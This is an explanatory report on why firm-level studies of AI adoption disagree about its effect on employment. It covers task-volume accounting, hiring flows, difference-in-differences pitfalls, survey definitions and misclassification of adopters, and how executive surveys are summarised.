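# Why Firm-Level Studies of AI Adoption Disagree About Employment

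## Why AI adoption can raise or lower a firm's employment

Economists increasingly study AI's effect on jobs by identifying firms that have started to use it, from survey answers, payments to software vendors or the wording of job adverts, and tracking their employment. Their results conflict. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked payments to AI vendors with workforce records at 21,559 US firms and found that the heaviest spenders grew their headcount by about 10 percent over the two years after adoption. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) combined an official Danish survey with payroll registers and found that, by late 2025, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen about 11 percent below their earlier employment path, relative to firms that reported no AI use. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues,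 2026), nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in four countries reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years.

Part of the conflict is about method, and most of this report deals with that. But even perfect measurement could turn up growth at one adopter and shrinkage at another, because a tool that makes workers more productive pushes employment in two directions at once. (An "adopter" here means any firm that a given study counts as using AI. The rule differs from study to study.)

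### Volume, task shares and output per worker

A useful place to start is an accounting identity from Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a study of programmers at large firms. Take one group of workers inside a firm, say its junior programmers. Let T be the number of tasks the firm needs done in a year, m the share of those tasks that it assigns to the group, and a the number of tasks that one worker in the group completes. The number of workers the firm needs in that group is

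L = (m × T) / a

A firm with 10,000 tasks a year that gives 40 percent of them to juniors, each of whom completes 100, needs 40 juniors. The same relation in terms of changes, using logarithms so that the parts add up, is

Δ ln L = Δ ln T + Δ ln m − Δ ln a

The change in a group's log labour equals the change in log task volume, plus the change in the log share of tasks that go to the group, minus the change in log output per worker. These changes are measured in log points, and an increase of 0.10 log points is about 10.5 percent. For the firm's workforce as a whole, the shares add up to one, so the share term m drops out, leaving only volume and output per worker. A task that software completes with no human help counts as more output per worker.

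Suppose a firm has 100 programmers and AI raises output per worker by 25 percent, from 100 tasks to 125. If the firm's volume of work grows by 10 percent, it needs 1.10/1.25 = 0.88 of its old workforce, or 88 programmers, a fall of 12 percent. If volume grows by 40 percent with the same tool and the same productivity gain, the firm needs 1.40/1.25 = 1.12 times its old workforce, or 112 programmers, a rise of 12 percent.

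Whether AI adoption raises or lowers a firm's employment depends on how much more work there is to do once work gets cheaper. Suppose that wages are the firm's only cost and that it passes the whole saving on to its customers. If output per worker rises 25 percent, the price falls 20 percent. If customers then buy 25 percent more, they spend the same total as before (1.25 × 0.80 = 1), and the firm needs the same number of workers. Headcount rises if customers spend more in total and falls if they spend less. Software that a firm writes for its own use has no customers, so the effect depends on how many projects the firm had shelved because they cost too much. *AI and jobs*, a review of the theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), lists the same forces for the whole economy: how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, how much of the work the technology automates,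 and whether new kinds of task appear. These forces vary in size, so theory can't settle whether employment will rise or fall.

Some of the extra volume may also be taken from competitors, which economists call business stealing. In that case, some of the jobs the adopter adds are offset by jobs lost at rivals, and a study that follows only the adopter will not count those losses.

The share term matters when we look at groups of workers within a firm. In the earlier example, the firm has 100 programmers, 40 of them junior, and volume grows by 40 percent. Suppose senior engineers now use AI to write much of the routine code they used to hand down, and the juniors' share of tasks drops from 40 to 30 percent. The firm then needs 1.40 × 0.75/1.25 = 0.84 of its former juniors, or about 34 people, and about 78 seniors, up from 60. Total employment rises 12 percent while junior employment falls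 16 percent, so a researcher who counts everybody and one who counts only recent graduates will correctly report opposite signs for the same firm.

The 25 percent productivity gain in the example is within the 15 to 30 percent range that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report for field experiments, and near the bottom of the 20 to 60 percent range they report for controlled trials. But those figures mostly describe particular tasks, which are only part of a job. Raymond and Dillon scored the job descriptions of software engineers and put coding activities at 47 percent of their duties. If coding also takes 47 percent of their hours, a tool that makes coding 25 percent faster cuts the time for the whole job to 0.53 + 0.47/1.25 = 0.906 of what it was, which raises output per worker by about 10 percent. Rice and Guerrini (2026) give other reasons why firms' results may not match the experiments,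 including adjustment costs, friction inside organisations and output that responds late.

AI adoption can also lower productivity. Programmers who spend longer checking and repairing generated code than they save by generating it complete fewer tasks, so a firm with the same workload needs more of them. Managers' expectations can also affect employment. A manager who expects the tool to raise productivity next year may leave posts empty this year. Raymond and Dillon note that they cannot separate that reaction from a response to actual gains in their short-run estimates.

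This identity helps in interpreting the estimates, though it is true by construction and predicts nothing. Researchers usually observe employment but not task volume, task shares or output per worker, so a finding that adopters' employment grew by 5 percent gives the net effect of all three. AI could have replaced a good deal of labour at those firms while their sales happened to rise sharply. Comparing two groups inside the same firm, such as junior and senior engineers, removes the volume term because both groups share it, and leaves the differences in task shares and productivity.

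### Hires, separations and headcount

"Employment" can mean a stock or a flow, and the choice affects the answer. Headcount is the stock, the number of people who work at a firm on a given date. The flows are hires, the people who join during a period, and separations, the people who leave during it, whether they resign, retire or lose their jobs. Headcount at the end of a month equals headcount at the start, plus hires, minus separations. A firm can therefore shrink without dismissing anybody, by replacing fewer of the people who leave.

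Firms hire few people each month relative to their headcount, so a large percentage fall in hiring takes a long time to show up in headcount. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, the average firm employs 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month. A year after a scheduled contract review that prompted some firms to buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower than at firms still waiting for their review. That is about 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 over a year, which is 2 percent of the average firm's technical workforce. The measured fall in headcount was 1.6 percent with a standard error of 1.8 points, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Raymond and Dillon calculate that if the hiring shortfall lasted a second year, the headcount gap would reach roughly 3.5 percent, about the smallest they could detect with that standard error.

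When a firm cuts hiring, its headcount after one year falls short of what it would have been by roughly its yearly hiring rate times the proportional cut. A firm that replaces a quarter of its staff each year and cuts hiring by a fifth ends the year 5 percent smaller. A firm that replaces a tenth of its staff and makes the same cut ends up 2 percent smaller, a gap that would be hard to distinguish from noise in most studies. Finding no effect on headcount after twelve months is therefore weak evidence that AI has changed nothing, particularly at firms where people stay a long time, though it is decent evidence against mass layoffs.

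A fall in separations can also hide a hiring slowdown. When many employers offer fewer jobs, their existing staff have fewer places to go, and some who would have resigned stay. This may have happened in France. *Generative AI*, a post by the Banque de France, the country's central bank, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen faster since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the tasks. Contract terminations were also falling, and total employment at firms that reported intensive AI use did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

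### The same firm without AI

Suppose a firm buys AI licences in January and employs 10 percent more people by December. The effect of AI on its employment is the difference between its December headcount and the headcount it would have had without the licences. Economists call the second number the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so every researcher has to find a stand-in, and the choice of stand-in accounts for a good part of the disagreement among studies.

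Comparing a firm only with its own past is a poor way to estimate what would have happened without AI, because the economy also changes over that time. Generative AI reached companies just as the technology sector was slowing. Raymond and Dillon found that even at firms that never adopted Copilot during their study, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 percent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. A firm that adopted Copilot halfway through that period would probably show a drop in hiring even if nobody there used it.

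Other firms at the same date face the same economy, but they differ from adopters in ways that affect employment, a problem called selection into adoption. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, early adopters were already hiring more workers each month before Copilot was released. They were also larger, with a higher share of technical staff and a lower share of juniors. If firms that are already expanding are quicker to buy AI, the gap in growth between adopters and other firms will partly reflect growth that would have happened without AI.

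The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change at adopters with the change at comparison firms over the same period. This cancels out permanent differences in size and shocks that affect all firms equally. For example, suppose two firms have 200 workers each. Firm A adopts AI and grows to 220, while Firm B does not adopt and grows to 208. The estimated effect of AI is A's gain of 20 minus B's gain of 8, an increase of 12 workers, or 6 percent of A's starting headcount.

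That estimate is right only if, without AI, A would have grown as much as B, an assumption economists call parallel trends. But in the year before adoption, A grew by 12 percent and B by 4 percent. This earlier gap in growth, called a pre-trend, makes B a poor guide to how A would have grown without AI. If A had kept growing at 12 percent, it would have reached 224 workers. Measured against that figure, AI reduced A's employment by 4 jobs, and the estimated effect changes from plus 6 percent to minus 2 percent with no change in the data on A.

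The correction can mislead too. If A's 12 percent came from a one-off boom, 224 is too high a benchmark and the true effect may be positive. For example, hiring at Raymond and Dillon's eventual adopters surged in 2021 and slowed throughout 2022, before the enterprise version of Copilot existed.

The studies in the opening paragraph each used a different method to estimate what a firm would have looked like without AI. Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would. Bonin and colleagues projected each firm's path from 2021 and 2022 and tested whether adopters strayed further from their projected paths than other firms did. Yotzov and colleagues relied on executives to judge this for their own firms.

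Researchers can check for pre-trends but not for parallel trends, because that assumption concerns what would have happened after the adoption date if the adopters had not adopted. Two firms may share an identical history until one of them wins a large contract, hires for it and buys AI in the same month. Or managers who have decided to run a leaner company may freeze hiring and buy AI as parts of the same plan. Bonin and colleagues write that AI use and employment in their own study are probably both products of a firm's overall strategy, so they do not claim to have found a causal effect. A convincing causal estimate needs something that pushes some firms to adopt earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, and few studies have this.

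### Which AI the studies measured

The word "AI" covers different technologies in different studies. Until late 2022 it mostly meant machine learning systems trained for one task, such as forecasting demand or flagging suspicious payments, at firms with the data and staff to run them. *AI and jobs* notes that these earlier tools also raised fears about jobs, and that widespread employment effects did not follow. Much of the firm-level literature still describes that period. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which tabulates firm studies by country, date and type of AI, includes US work on job vacancies from 2007 to 2019 and French work on survey answers from 2018 to 2020.

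ChatGPT's release in November 2022 began a second period, in which firms could subscribe to general-purpose chat and code-completion tools and use them without machine-learning staff. GitHub launched the enterprise version of Copilot in January 2023. During the years that Raymond and Dillon cover, its two main features were suggestions that complete code as a programmer types and a chat window for questions about the firm's existing code. In Denmark, text and code generation drove almost all of the growth in adoption between 2023 and 2025. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes model capabilities as "very limited" in 2022 and significantly more advanced by 2024, which makes a direct effect on hiring more plausible in 2024 than in 2022.

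Since 2025 firms have also been buying agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a given goal, such as editing files and running tests, while a person reviews the result. Enterprise versions of two prominent coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor, came out in August and October 2025. By November 2026, according to Raymond and Dillon, the large language models behind these agents could match or beat people at certain tasks in programming, mathematics, law and finance.

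Very little of the employment evidence covers this last period. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025. The Danish results run to late 2025 but cover firms that started using AI in 2023, when the available product was a chatbot. Kharazian and colleagues follow firms until February 2026 and count spending on coding agents, though most of the adoption they observe came earlier. Some datasets span the break, such as one in the same table that covers Europe and America from 2019 to 2024. An average over those years mixes firms that trained their own forecasting models with firms that bought chatbot subscriptions.

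## How surveys decide which firms use AI

Most official data on which firms use AI come from asking them, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked. At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of US firms used AI according to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to businesses every two weeks. The figure was 78 percent in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among senior executives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Board, compares the two figures. Both date from November and December 2025, so growth in AI use between the surveys can't explain the gap.

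### Firms or workers

The 18 percent figure is the share of firms that use AI, while the 78 percent figure weights each firm by its number of employees and so estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The two measures can differ widely in the US, where firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56.2 percent of workers. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, adoption would be 0.9 percent by the first measure and 56.2 percent by the second.

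Allen considers this difference, together with the difference in samples, the most important reason for the gap, but it probably explains less than half of the gap. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers by employment and got 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where Census respondents report the most AI use, only 50 to 60 percent of firms use it. Without weights, the Atlanta figure falls to 69.4 percent, but that still isn't the rate for a typical US firm, because 27 percent of the firms in the Atlanta sample have 250 or more employees.

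### The wording of the question

EIG (2026), a US think tank, warns that respondents may not understand a technical definition of AI, and that a vague, broad or narrow one can raise or lower measured use. The Census Bureau started with a narrow definition. From September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau wanted to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A furniture maker that used AI only to write its adverts and sort its invoices could truthfully answer no.

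In November 2025 the bureau replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions". Under the old wording, EIG reports, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. The first survey with the new wording gave 17.3 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the bureau's releases. The bureau did not run the two questions side by side. A federal shutdown interrupted the series between them, from 6 October to 16 November, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Some of the jump must therefore be real growth, but not much. Allen puts growth under the old wording at 3.9 points over the year to September, or about a third of a point a month, so two months of growth would account for less than one of the seven points.

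The new wording also changed which firms looked like users. Measured adoption rose by 7.5 points in manufacturing, from roughly 5 percent to 12, and by 10.6 points in professional services, from roughly 23 percent to 33. Professional firms had appeared nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI, and now appeared less than three times as likely. The software developer Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share of firms with 250 or more employees answering yes rose from around 12 percent in September 2025 to around 30 percent by February 2026. Anyone who had used the old question to identify AI users would have misclassified many AI-using manufacturers and large companies as non-users.

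The series then rose to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, when the bureau changed the question again. Following an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change seems to have made little difference.

For the Atlanta Fed survey, Yotzov and colleagues instead gave executives a list of technologies and asked which ones their business currently used: machine learning for data processing, text generation with large language models, visual content creation, image processing, robotics, autonomous vehicles, or other. A firm that selects any item counts as an adopter, even if it is a warehouse that uses robots but no chatbot. Still, 54 percent of the US sample reported using large language models, so robots are not the main reason for the high adoption figure.

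European data give some idea of how much the wording could explain. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, shows firms a list of eight technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any business purpose. Across European countries, the share of firms that do is on average five times the share that use AI in production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). If that relationship held in the US, where 10 percent of firms reported production use in October 2025, 45 percent would report any use. On the new Census question, 17 percent did. The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that the list explains some of the gap, because the Census Bureau asks a single general question with a few examples. Eurostat also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the economists found that this made little difference.

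### Who answers, and what they know

The Census Bureau invites businesses by letter or email, and the person who replies may be an owner, an office manager or a bookkeeper. In the last four surveys of 2025, 10 to 11 percent of respondents said they did not know whether the business used AI. Even if all of those firms used it, the adoption rate would be only about 29 percent.

The Atlanta Fed recruits survey respondents by telephone, verifies their positions and does not pay them. About 70 percent are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that such people know best what their firms are doing. Allen points out that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas shortly after ChatGPT's release they may have felt pressure not to report it, because companies were worried about security. Nobody seems to have measured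 either bias.

Nonresponse can also distort the measured rate of AI use. When the Census Bureau added a longer set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026, about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 percent according to Bonney and colleagues. The bureau reweights the answers to correct for differences in response by state, sector and size, but this cannot correct for AI users being more or less likely to reply than similar firms that don't use AI. A measured rate of 18 percent would mean a true rate of about 30 percent if users were half as likely to reply as non-users, and about 10 percent if they were twice as likely. The bureau also drew its late 2025 sample from a 2023 business register, so it probably missed the newest firms, and Yotzov and colleagues find higher use at younger firms.

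The Atlanta panel has a similar problem. Its 1,032 respondents in November 2025 were all executives who had agreed to fill in a monthly survey. Yotzov and colleagues show that the panel's sales and employment figures closely track the national totals. This suggests that the mix of firms is representative, but it doesn't test the answers about AI.

Workers' informal use is harder for surveys to classify. Someone who pastes a report into a free chatbot is using AI at work, but their employer may not know, or may not regard it as something the business does. EIG notes that others use AI without realising it because a vendor has built it into their software. In the Census supplement, workers used generative AI at 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms reported using AI in a business function. Each group included firms that were not in the other.

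A separate survey of individuals suggests that even the 23 percent is too low. In November 2025, 41 percent of US workers reported using generative AI for their jobs, so at least 41 percent must have had an employer where somebody used it. The employment-weighted Census figures are 32 percent for business functions and 41 percent for worker use, and the second would be right only if everyone at those firms used AI. The two surveys cover somewhat different workers (the Census Bureau leaves out public administration, for example), but firms almost certainly under-report AI use.

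Counting all informal use creates the opposite problem, because almost every large firm then counts as an adopter and the measure mostly reflects firm size. If one worker in twenty uses AI, independently of the others, a firm of five people has a 23 percent chance of employing at least one user, and a firm of a hundred has a 99 percent chance.

### Europe's missing year

To date a firm's first use of AI, a researcher needs one survey in which the firm reports none and a later one in which it reports some. Eurostat did not ask about AI in 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) lists Eurostat's AI adoption rates for EU enterprises as 7.65 percent in 2021, 8.06 percent in 2023, 13.48 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025.

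A firm that answered no in 2021 and yes in 2023 may have bought a forecasting system in early 2022 or chatbot subscriptions in the spring of 2023, and the survey doesn't show which. If the firm had 100 workers at the end of 2021, adopted AI straight away, and lost three workers a year as a result, it would have 97 at the end of 2022 and 94 at the end of 2023. A researcher who dates the adoption to 2023 and measures from the end of 2022 would find a fall of three workers instead of six. One who projects the firm's path from its 2021 and 2022 employment would mistake the early losses for its normal trend and find no effect.

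Bonin and colleagues use that second method in Denmark, where it works because Statistics Denmark kept asking about AI in 2022. They can identify firms that reported no AI use that year and some in 2023. They don't go back further because the Danish question changed after 2021. Elsewhere in Europe, the earliest adopters whose start researchers can date to a single year began between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. That leaves out the firms with the longest experience of chatbots.

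### What misclassification does to an employment estimate

Suppose that 60 percent of firms use AI, a figure between the official and executive rates, but only 20 percent answer yes, all of them truthfully. Out of 100 firms, the comparison group then contains 80, of which 40 use AI. Suppose also that AI reduces employment by 6 percent at every firm that uses it, and that employment is otherwise flat. Employment falls by 6 percent at the reported users and by 3 percent on average at the reported non-users, because half of them use AI. Difference-in-differences gives −6 − (−3) = −3 percent, which is half the true effect, even without selection into adoption.

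More generally, if t is the share of firms that use AI and c is the share that say they do, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (1 − t)/(1 − c).

| Firms that use AI | Firms that answer yes | Measured effect when the true effect is −6% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | −4.7% |
| 60% | 10% | −2.7% |
| 60% | 20% | −3.0% |
| 80% | 20% | −1.5% |

Doubling the share of firms that report using AI, slightly more than the Census rewording achieved, hardly improves the estimate when 60 percent of firms use AI. The spread of AI matters more, because as more firms adopt it without reporting it, the same survey will yield smaller effects even if AI's effect on each firm stays the same.

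The error doesn't always shrink the estimate, because AI may affect some firms more than others. A question about using AI to produce goods or services probably draws most of its yes answers from heavy users. Suppose 20 firms in 100 use AI heavily and lose 12 percent of their staff, while another 40 use it lightly and lose 3 percent, so the average user still loses 6 percent. If only the heavy users answer yes, they shrink by 12 percent and the comparison group by 1.5 percent, and the estimate is −10.5 percent. That is roughly right for heavy use but nearly double the average effect across all users.

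Misclassifying firms can even give the estimated effect the wrong sign. Denteh and Kédagni (2022) show in *Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models* that misclassified firms enter the estimate with zero or negative weight. If the 20 reported users lose 2 percent of their staff and the 40 unreported users lose 8 percent, the comparison group shrinks by 4 percent on average. The estimated effect is then plus 2 percentage points, although AI reduced employment at every firm that used it. Denteh and Kédagni propose using outside information on how many firms are misclassified to calculate a range for the true effect. For AI, that range would be wide because the surveys differ so much on how many firms use it.

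*Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) shows that parallel trends can hold between true users and true non-users and still fail between the groups that a survey creates. Suppose that in the first example, where the true effect is −6 percent, both users and non-users would have grown by 2 percent on average without AI. Among the users, though, the 20 that answer yes would have grown by 4 percent and the 40 that answer no by 1 percent, perhaps because managers at expanding firms are more eager to mention a pilot project. The estimate is then −0.5 percent instead of −6 percent.

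### Payments, licences and job adverts

Some researchers use payment records instead of asking firms. Kharazian and colleagues count a firm as an adopter once it makes sustained payments to AI vendors through Ramp, a company that processes card and bill payments for businesses. These records show when a firm paid and how much, which a yes-or-no question can't. But they leave out free accounts and AI built into software the firm already buys. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards technology-minded firms and knowledge work, though they think it still understates actual use. Their adoption rate is closer to the executives' figures than to the share of firms that report using AI in the Census survey.

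Licence records for a single product, such as the GitHub Copilot contracts that Raymond and Dillon study, also give the date of adoption, but they don't cover other products. If programmers at a firm without Copilot use a rival assistant or their own ChatGPT accounts, the firm goes into the comparison group as though it had no AI, and the calculation above applies.

Job adverts are the most indirect of these sources. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) summarises a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger that counts firms as adopters if they have advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the business. This misses firms that buy subscriptions for their existing staff and hire no specialist. A firm also has to be hiring before it can count as an adopter, which is awkward when the question is whether adopters hire more or fewer people.

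## What executives say AI has done to their headcount

Researchers can estimate what a firm's employment would have been without AI by asking its executives, whose judgement then replaces a comparison group.

### Four countries, one question

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years". Respondents could choose a rise or fall of more than 5 percent, a rise or fall of less than 5 percent, or no impact. The researchers then asked what effect executives expected over the next three years.

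In Germany, 95 percent of firms said AI had no impact on their headcount, as did 89 percent in the US and the UK and 81 percent in Australia. To calculate an average, the researchers counted each small change as 2.5 percent and each large one as 7.5 percent. The average effect across the four countries was zero, with small falls in the UK (0.14 percent) and the US (0.09 percent) and small rises in Germany (0.07 percent) and Australia (0.32 percent). Only the Australian figures weight all firms equally regardless of size, which may explain part of the difference.

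Executives expect AI to affect headcount more over the next three years. About 63 percent foresee no impact, but 26 percent expect AI to reduce their headcount, including 8 percent who expect a fall of more than 5 percent. On average, executives expect a fall of 0.7 percent, which the researchers equate to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US executives expect a fall of 1.2 percent and UK executives 1.4 percent, while the German and Australian averages are close to zero. In early 2025, less than a year earlier, UK executives had forecast a fall of only 0.8 percent.

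In December 2025 the researchers asked about 3,000 US employees the same questions about their own employers and got different answers. On average, employees thought AI had raised employment by 0.3 percent over the previous three years and would raise it by another 0.5 percent over the next three. The sample included only people who had worked for pay in the previous week, so it left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Employees also rarely see hiring budgets. Executives' forecasts probably deserve more weight, because executives will make many of the employment decisions.

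### What finance chiefs expect

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, over the same winter. The executives estimated the percentage change in total employment due to AI in 2025 and forecast the change for 2026. For 2025, the average was almost exactly zero at both large and small firms. For 2026, on average, executives at firms with 500 or more employees expected AI to cut headcount by 0.7 percent, while those at smaller firms expected a rise of just under 0.1 percent.

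After reweighting the answers to match the US economy, the researchers put the expected loss for 2026 at about 502,000 jobs, less than 0.4 percent of the workforce. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 262,000 to 741,000. It accounts for random variation in which firms answered, but not for CFOs misjudging what AI does. About three-quarters of the expected loss is in finance and in high-skill services such as information and professional services.

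CFOs expect larger changes in the kinds of workers firms employ. Routine clerical staff make up 19 percent of the average firm's workforce, and CFOs expect that share to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms. They expect technical staff such as engineers and data analysts to make up some of the difference, mostly at small firms. If they are right, much of the change will happen between firms, as large ones cut clerical jobs and small ones add technical jobs. In open-ended answers about which roles AI would replace or enhance, CFOs mentioned replacement about twice as often as enhancement for office and administrative work, but mentioned enhancement more often for computing jobs.

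The CFOs' answers about productivity are harder to reconcile. Asked directly, they said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated the gain from the revenue and employment changes that the same CFOs credited to AI, they got 0.6 percent. For 2026 the two figures were 3.0 and 1.8 percent. The researchers call this a gap between perceived and measured productivity, but the "measured" figure also comes from the CFOs' estimates, not from company accounts.

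With headcount unchanged, a 1.8 percent rise in output per worker means 1.8 percent more work done, yet the CFOs reported only about 0.6 percent more revenue. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue will rise later and that some of the gain is in quality. Firms may also have cut prices, or staff may have spent the saved time on work that brings in no money. CFOs may also overrate tools they approved buying. The explanation matters for jobs because a firm whose staff really can do 1.8 percent more work will need fewer of them if sales don't catch up.

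Rounding may account for some of the gap too. The smallest increase a CFO could report was 1 to 5 percent. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.9 percent and cut its employment by 0.9 percent, the CFO would report no change in either. Output per worker would be up 1.8 percent, which the researchers count as 3 percent, the midpoint of the band. They found similar results using the top or bottom of each band, but that doesn't solve the problem if they still counted "little to no change" as zero.

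### Estimating a firm that doesn't exist

To answer "no impact", an executive has to estimate the counterfactual from memory, because the payroll department can supply only the firm's actual headcount.

The CFO survey can easily miss posts left unfilled because of AI. Its median firm has 118 employees, so one unfilled post is 0.85 percent of the workforce, and the smallest decrease a CFO can report starts at 1 percent. If every firm of that size had left one post unfilled because of AI, all their CFOs could truthfully have answered "little to no change", and the estimated effect would have been zero. The true effect of 0.85 percent would have been more than twice the fall that CFOs expect across the economy in 2026.

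Executives also expect much of the adjustment to come through hiring. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the UK executives who expected AI to reduce employment how this would happen, and they attributed around two-thirds of the reduction to hiring fewer people. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues traced the adopters' shortfall to lower recruitment, not layoffs. A finance chief would notice a cancelled graduate intake, but perhaps not four teams that each delayed replacing someone.

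Senior executives may also know little about how other departments use AI. In the four-country survey, 28 percent of respondents did not use it themselves in a typical week, and average use was 1.5 hours. A finance chief sees managers' requests for staff, but doesn't see when a manager decides not to make one because a chatbot now drafts the monthly reports.

This may help explain why large firms report bigger cuts. In a 2026 report for S&P Global, a financial data company, De Lima, Johnston and Malin also found that large firms expected AI to cut jobs while small ones expected it to add them. They note that 44 percent of organisations with 10,000 or more employees have a clear, documented AI strategy, and suggest that such firms may see more clearly where AI can be applied. A firm with a written staffing plan can count the posts it has dropped, but the owner of a 30-person firm may never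 have planned the hire that AI made unnecessary. In the Danish payroll data, by contrast, the whole shortfall is at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Both results could be right, since the countries and periods differ, but executives at small firms may be missing an effect that payroll records pick up.

Executives may also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's effect. Attributing a job cut to AI sounds better than admitting that sales are weak, and denying any effect avoids alarming the staff. De Lima and colleagues point out that 83 percent of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large firms worldwide, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year before. They conclude that AI can't be the only cause, so executives at those companies have to estimate how much of the fall AI caused.

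Two of the UK results suggest that this division isn't clear-cut. Executives in accommodation and food, where firms are the least likely to use AI, attributed one of the largest past falls in employment to it, at 0.4 percent. Hotels and restaurants may have had other reasons to cut staff. And firms that expected to grow 10 percentage points faster in 2025 forecast an effect of AI on their jobs that was about 0.5 points more favourable, after the researchers allowed for size, sector and other characteristics. The average forecast was a fall of 0.9 percent. AI may do more for employment at firms with growing demand, as the theory implies, or executives who are optimistic about their business may also be optimistic about AI. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that layoffs tied to AI announcements have a measurable link to productivity, but managers'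 optimism about AI does not.

Surveys of this kind still have an advantage over outside data. Outside data can show only that a firm bought AI licences in March and stopped hiring in April, while the finance chief probably knows whether it stopped because of the licences or because it had lost a customer in February. Executives also know why they bought the tools. In S&P Global's research, 24 percent of organisations named reducing headcount as an aim of their AI projects, and 64 percent named process efficiency. Executives can also report effects that a comparison between firms would miss, such as one that is equally large at the firm's competitors.

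Executives' forecasts of total employment are also informative. Yotzov and colleagues checked one set of about 40,700 forecasts a year later and found that firms that had predicted 10 percentage points more employment growth grew by 4.7 points more. The researchers take this as grounds for trusting the AI forecasts. It shows that executives know something about where their headcount is going, but nobody can check the part they attribute to AI. Similarly, CFOs who described roles that AI would replace also gave lower figures for AI's effect on employment, which shows that they answered consistently but doesn't show that they were right.

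Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no impact on their headcount. Their answers are good evidence against large AI-related layoffs at most firms by the end of 2025, but weak evidence about hiring or about headcount changes of 1 or 2 percent.

### Averages, shares and balances

A survey's overall finding also depends on how researchers summarise the answers. Suppose 100 firms answer the question about the past three years. Ninety report no effect, seven report that AI cut their headcount by 2.5 percent, and three report that AI raised theirs by 7.5 percent. One of the seven employs 5,000 people, and every other firm employs 100.

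| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of firms reporting no effect | 90% |
| Share reporting a rise minus share reporting a fall | −4 points |
| Average effect, counting each firm equally | +0.05% |
| Average effect, weighting firms by employment | −0.8% |

Four researchers could correctly describe the same executives' answers in different ways. One could report that AI has hardly affected employment, another that more firms are cutting jobs than adding them, a third that AI has slightly raised employment at the average firm, and a fourth that about 118 jobs were lost among 14,900 workers.

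De Lima and colleagues use the second statistic, the net balance, which is the percentage of firms reporting that AI increased their workforce minus the percentage reporting that it reduced it. Over the past 12 months, the net balance was −5 overall, +9 in Italy and −6 in the UK. The expected net balance for the year ahead was −2 overall, +3 for small firms and −13 for large ones.

A net balance doesn't show how large the changes were or how many firms reported one. A balance of −5 could mean that 1 percent of firms added jobs and 6 percent cut them, or that 40 percent added and 45 percent cut. The same answers could produce both the −13 for large firms and the 0.7 percent fall that large firms expect in the CFO survey. If 20 percent of firms expected cuts averaging 5 percent and 7 percent expected increases averaging 4 percent, the balance would be −13 and the average effect about −0.7 percent.

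The four-country forecasts allow the same comparison with real answers. In them, 26 percent of firms expect headcount to fall and about 11 percent expect it to rise, so the net balance is −15 and 37 percent expect some change. The average expected effect is a 0.7 percent fall. In the CFO survey, 44 percent of respondents described at least some roles that AI would replace, but the expected job loss was under half a percent. These figures can differ because staff whose tasks disappear can move to other work in the same firm.

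The results also depend on the period covered. S&P Global's balance covers 12 months, the four-country averages three years, and the US Census Bureau's question the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) tabulates the bureau's most recent answers, which were 2.3 percent for an increase and 2.0 percent for a decrease, a balance of +0.3. A firm that cut one job in 2024 because of AI should report a fall in the four-country survey and no change in the other two.

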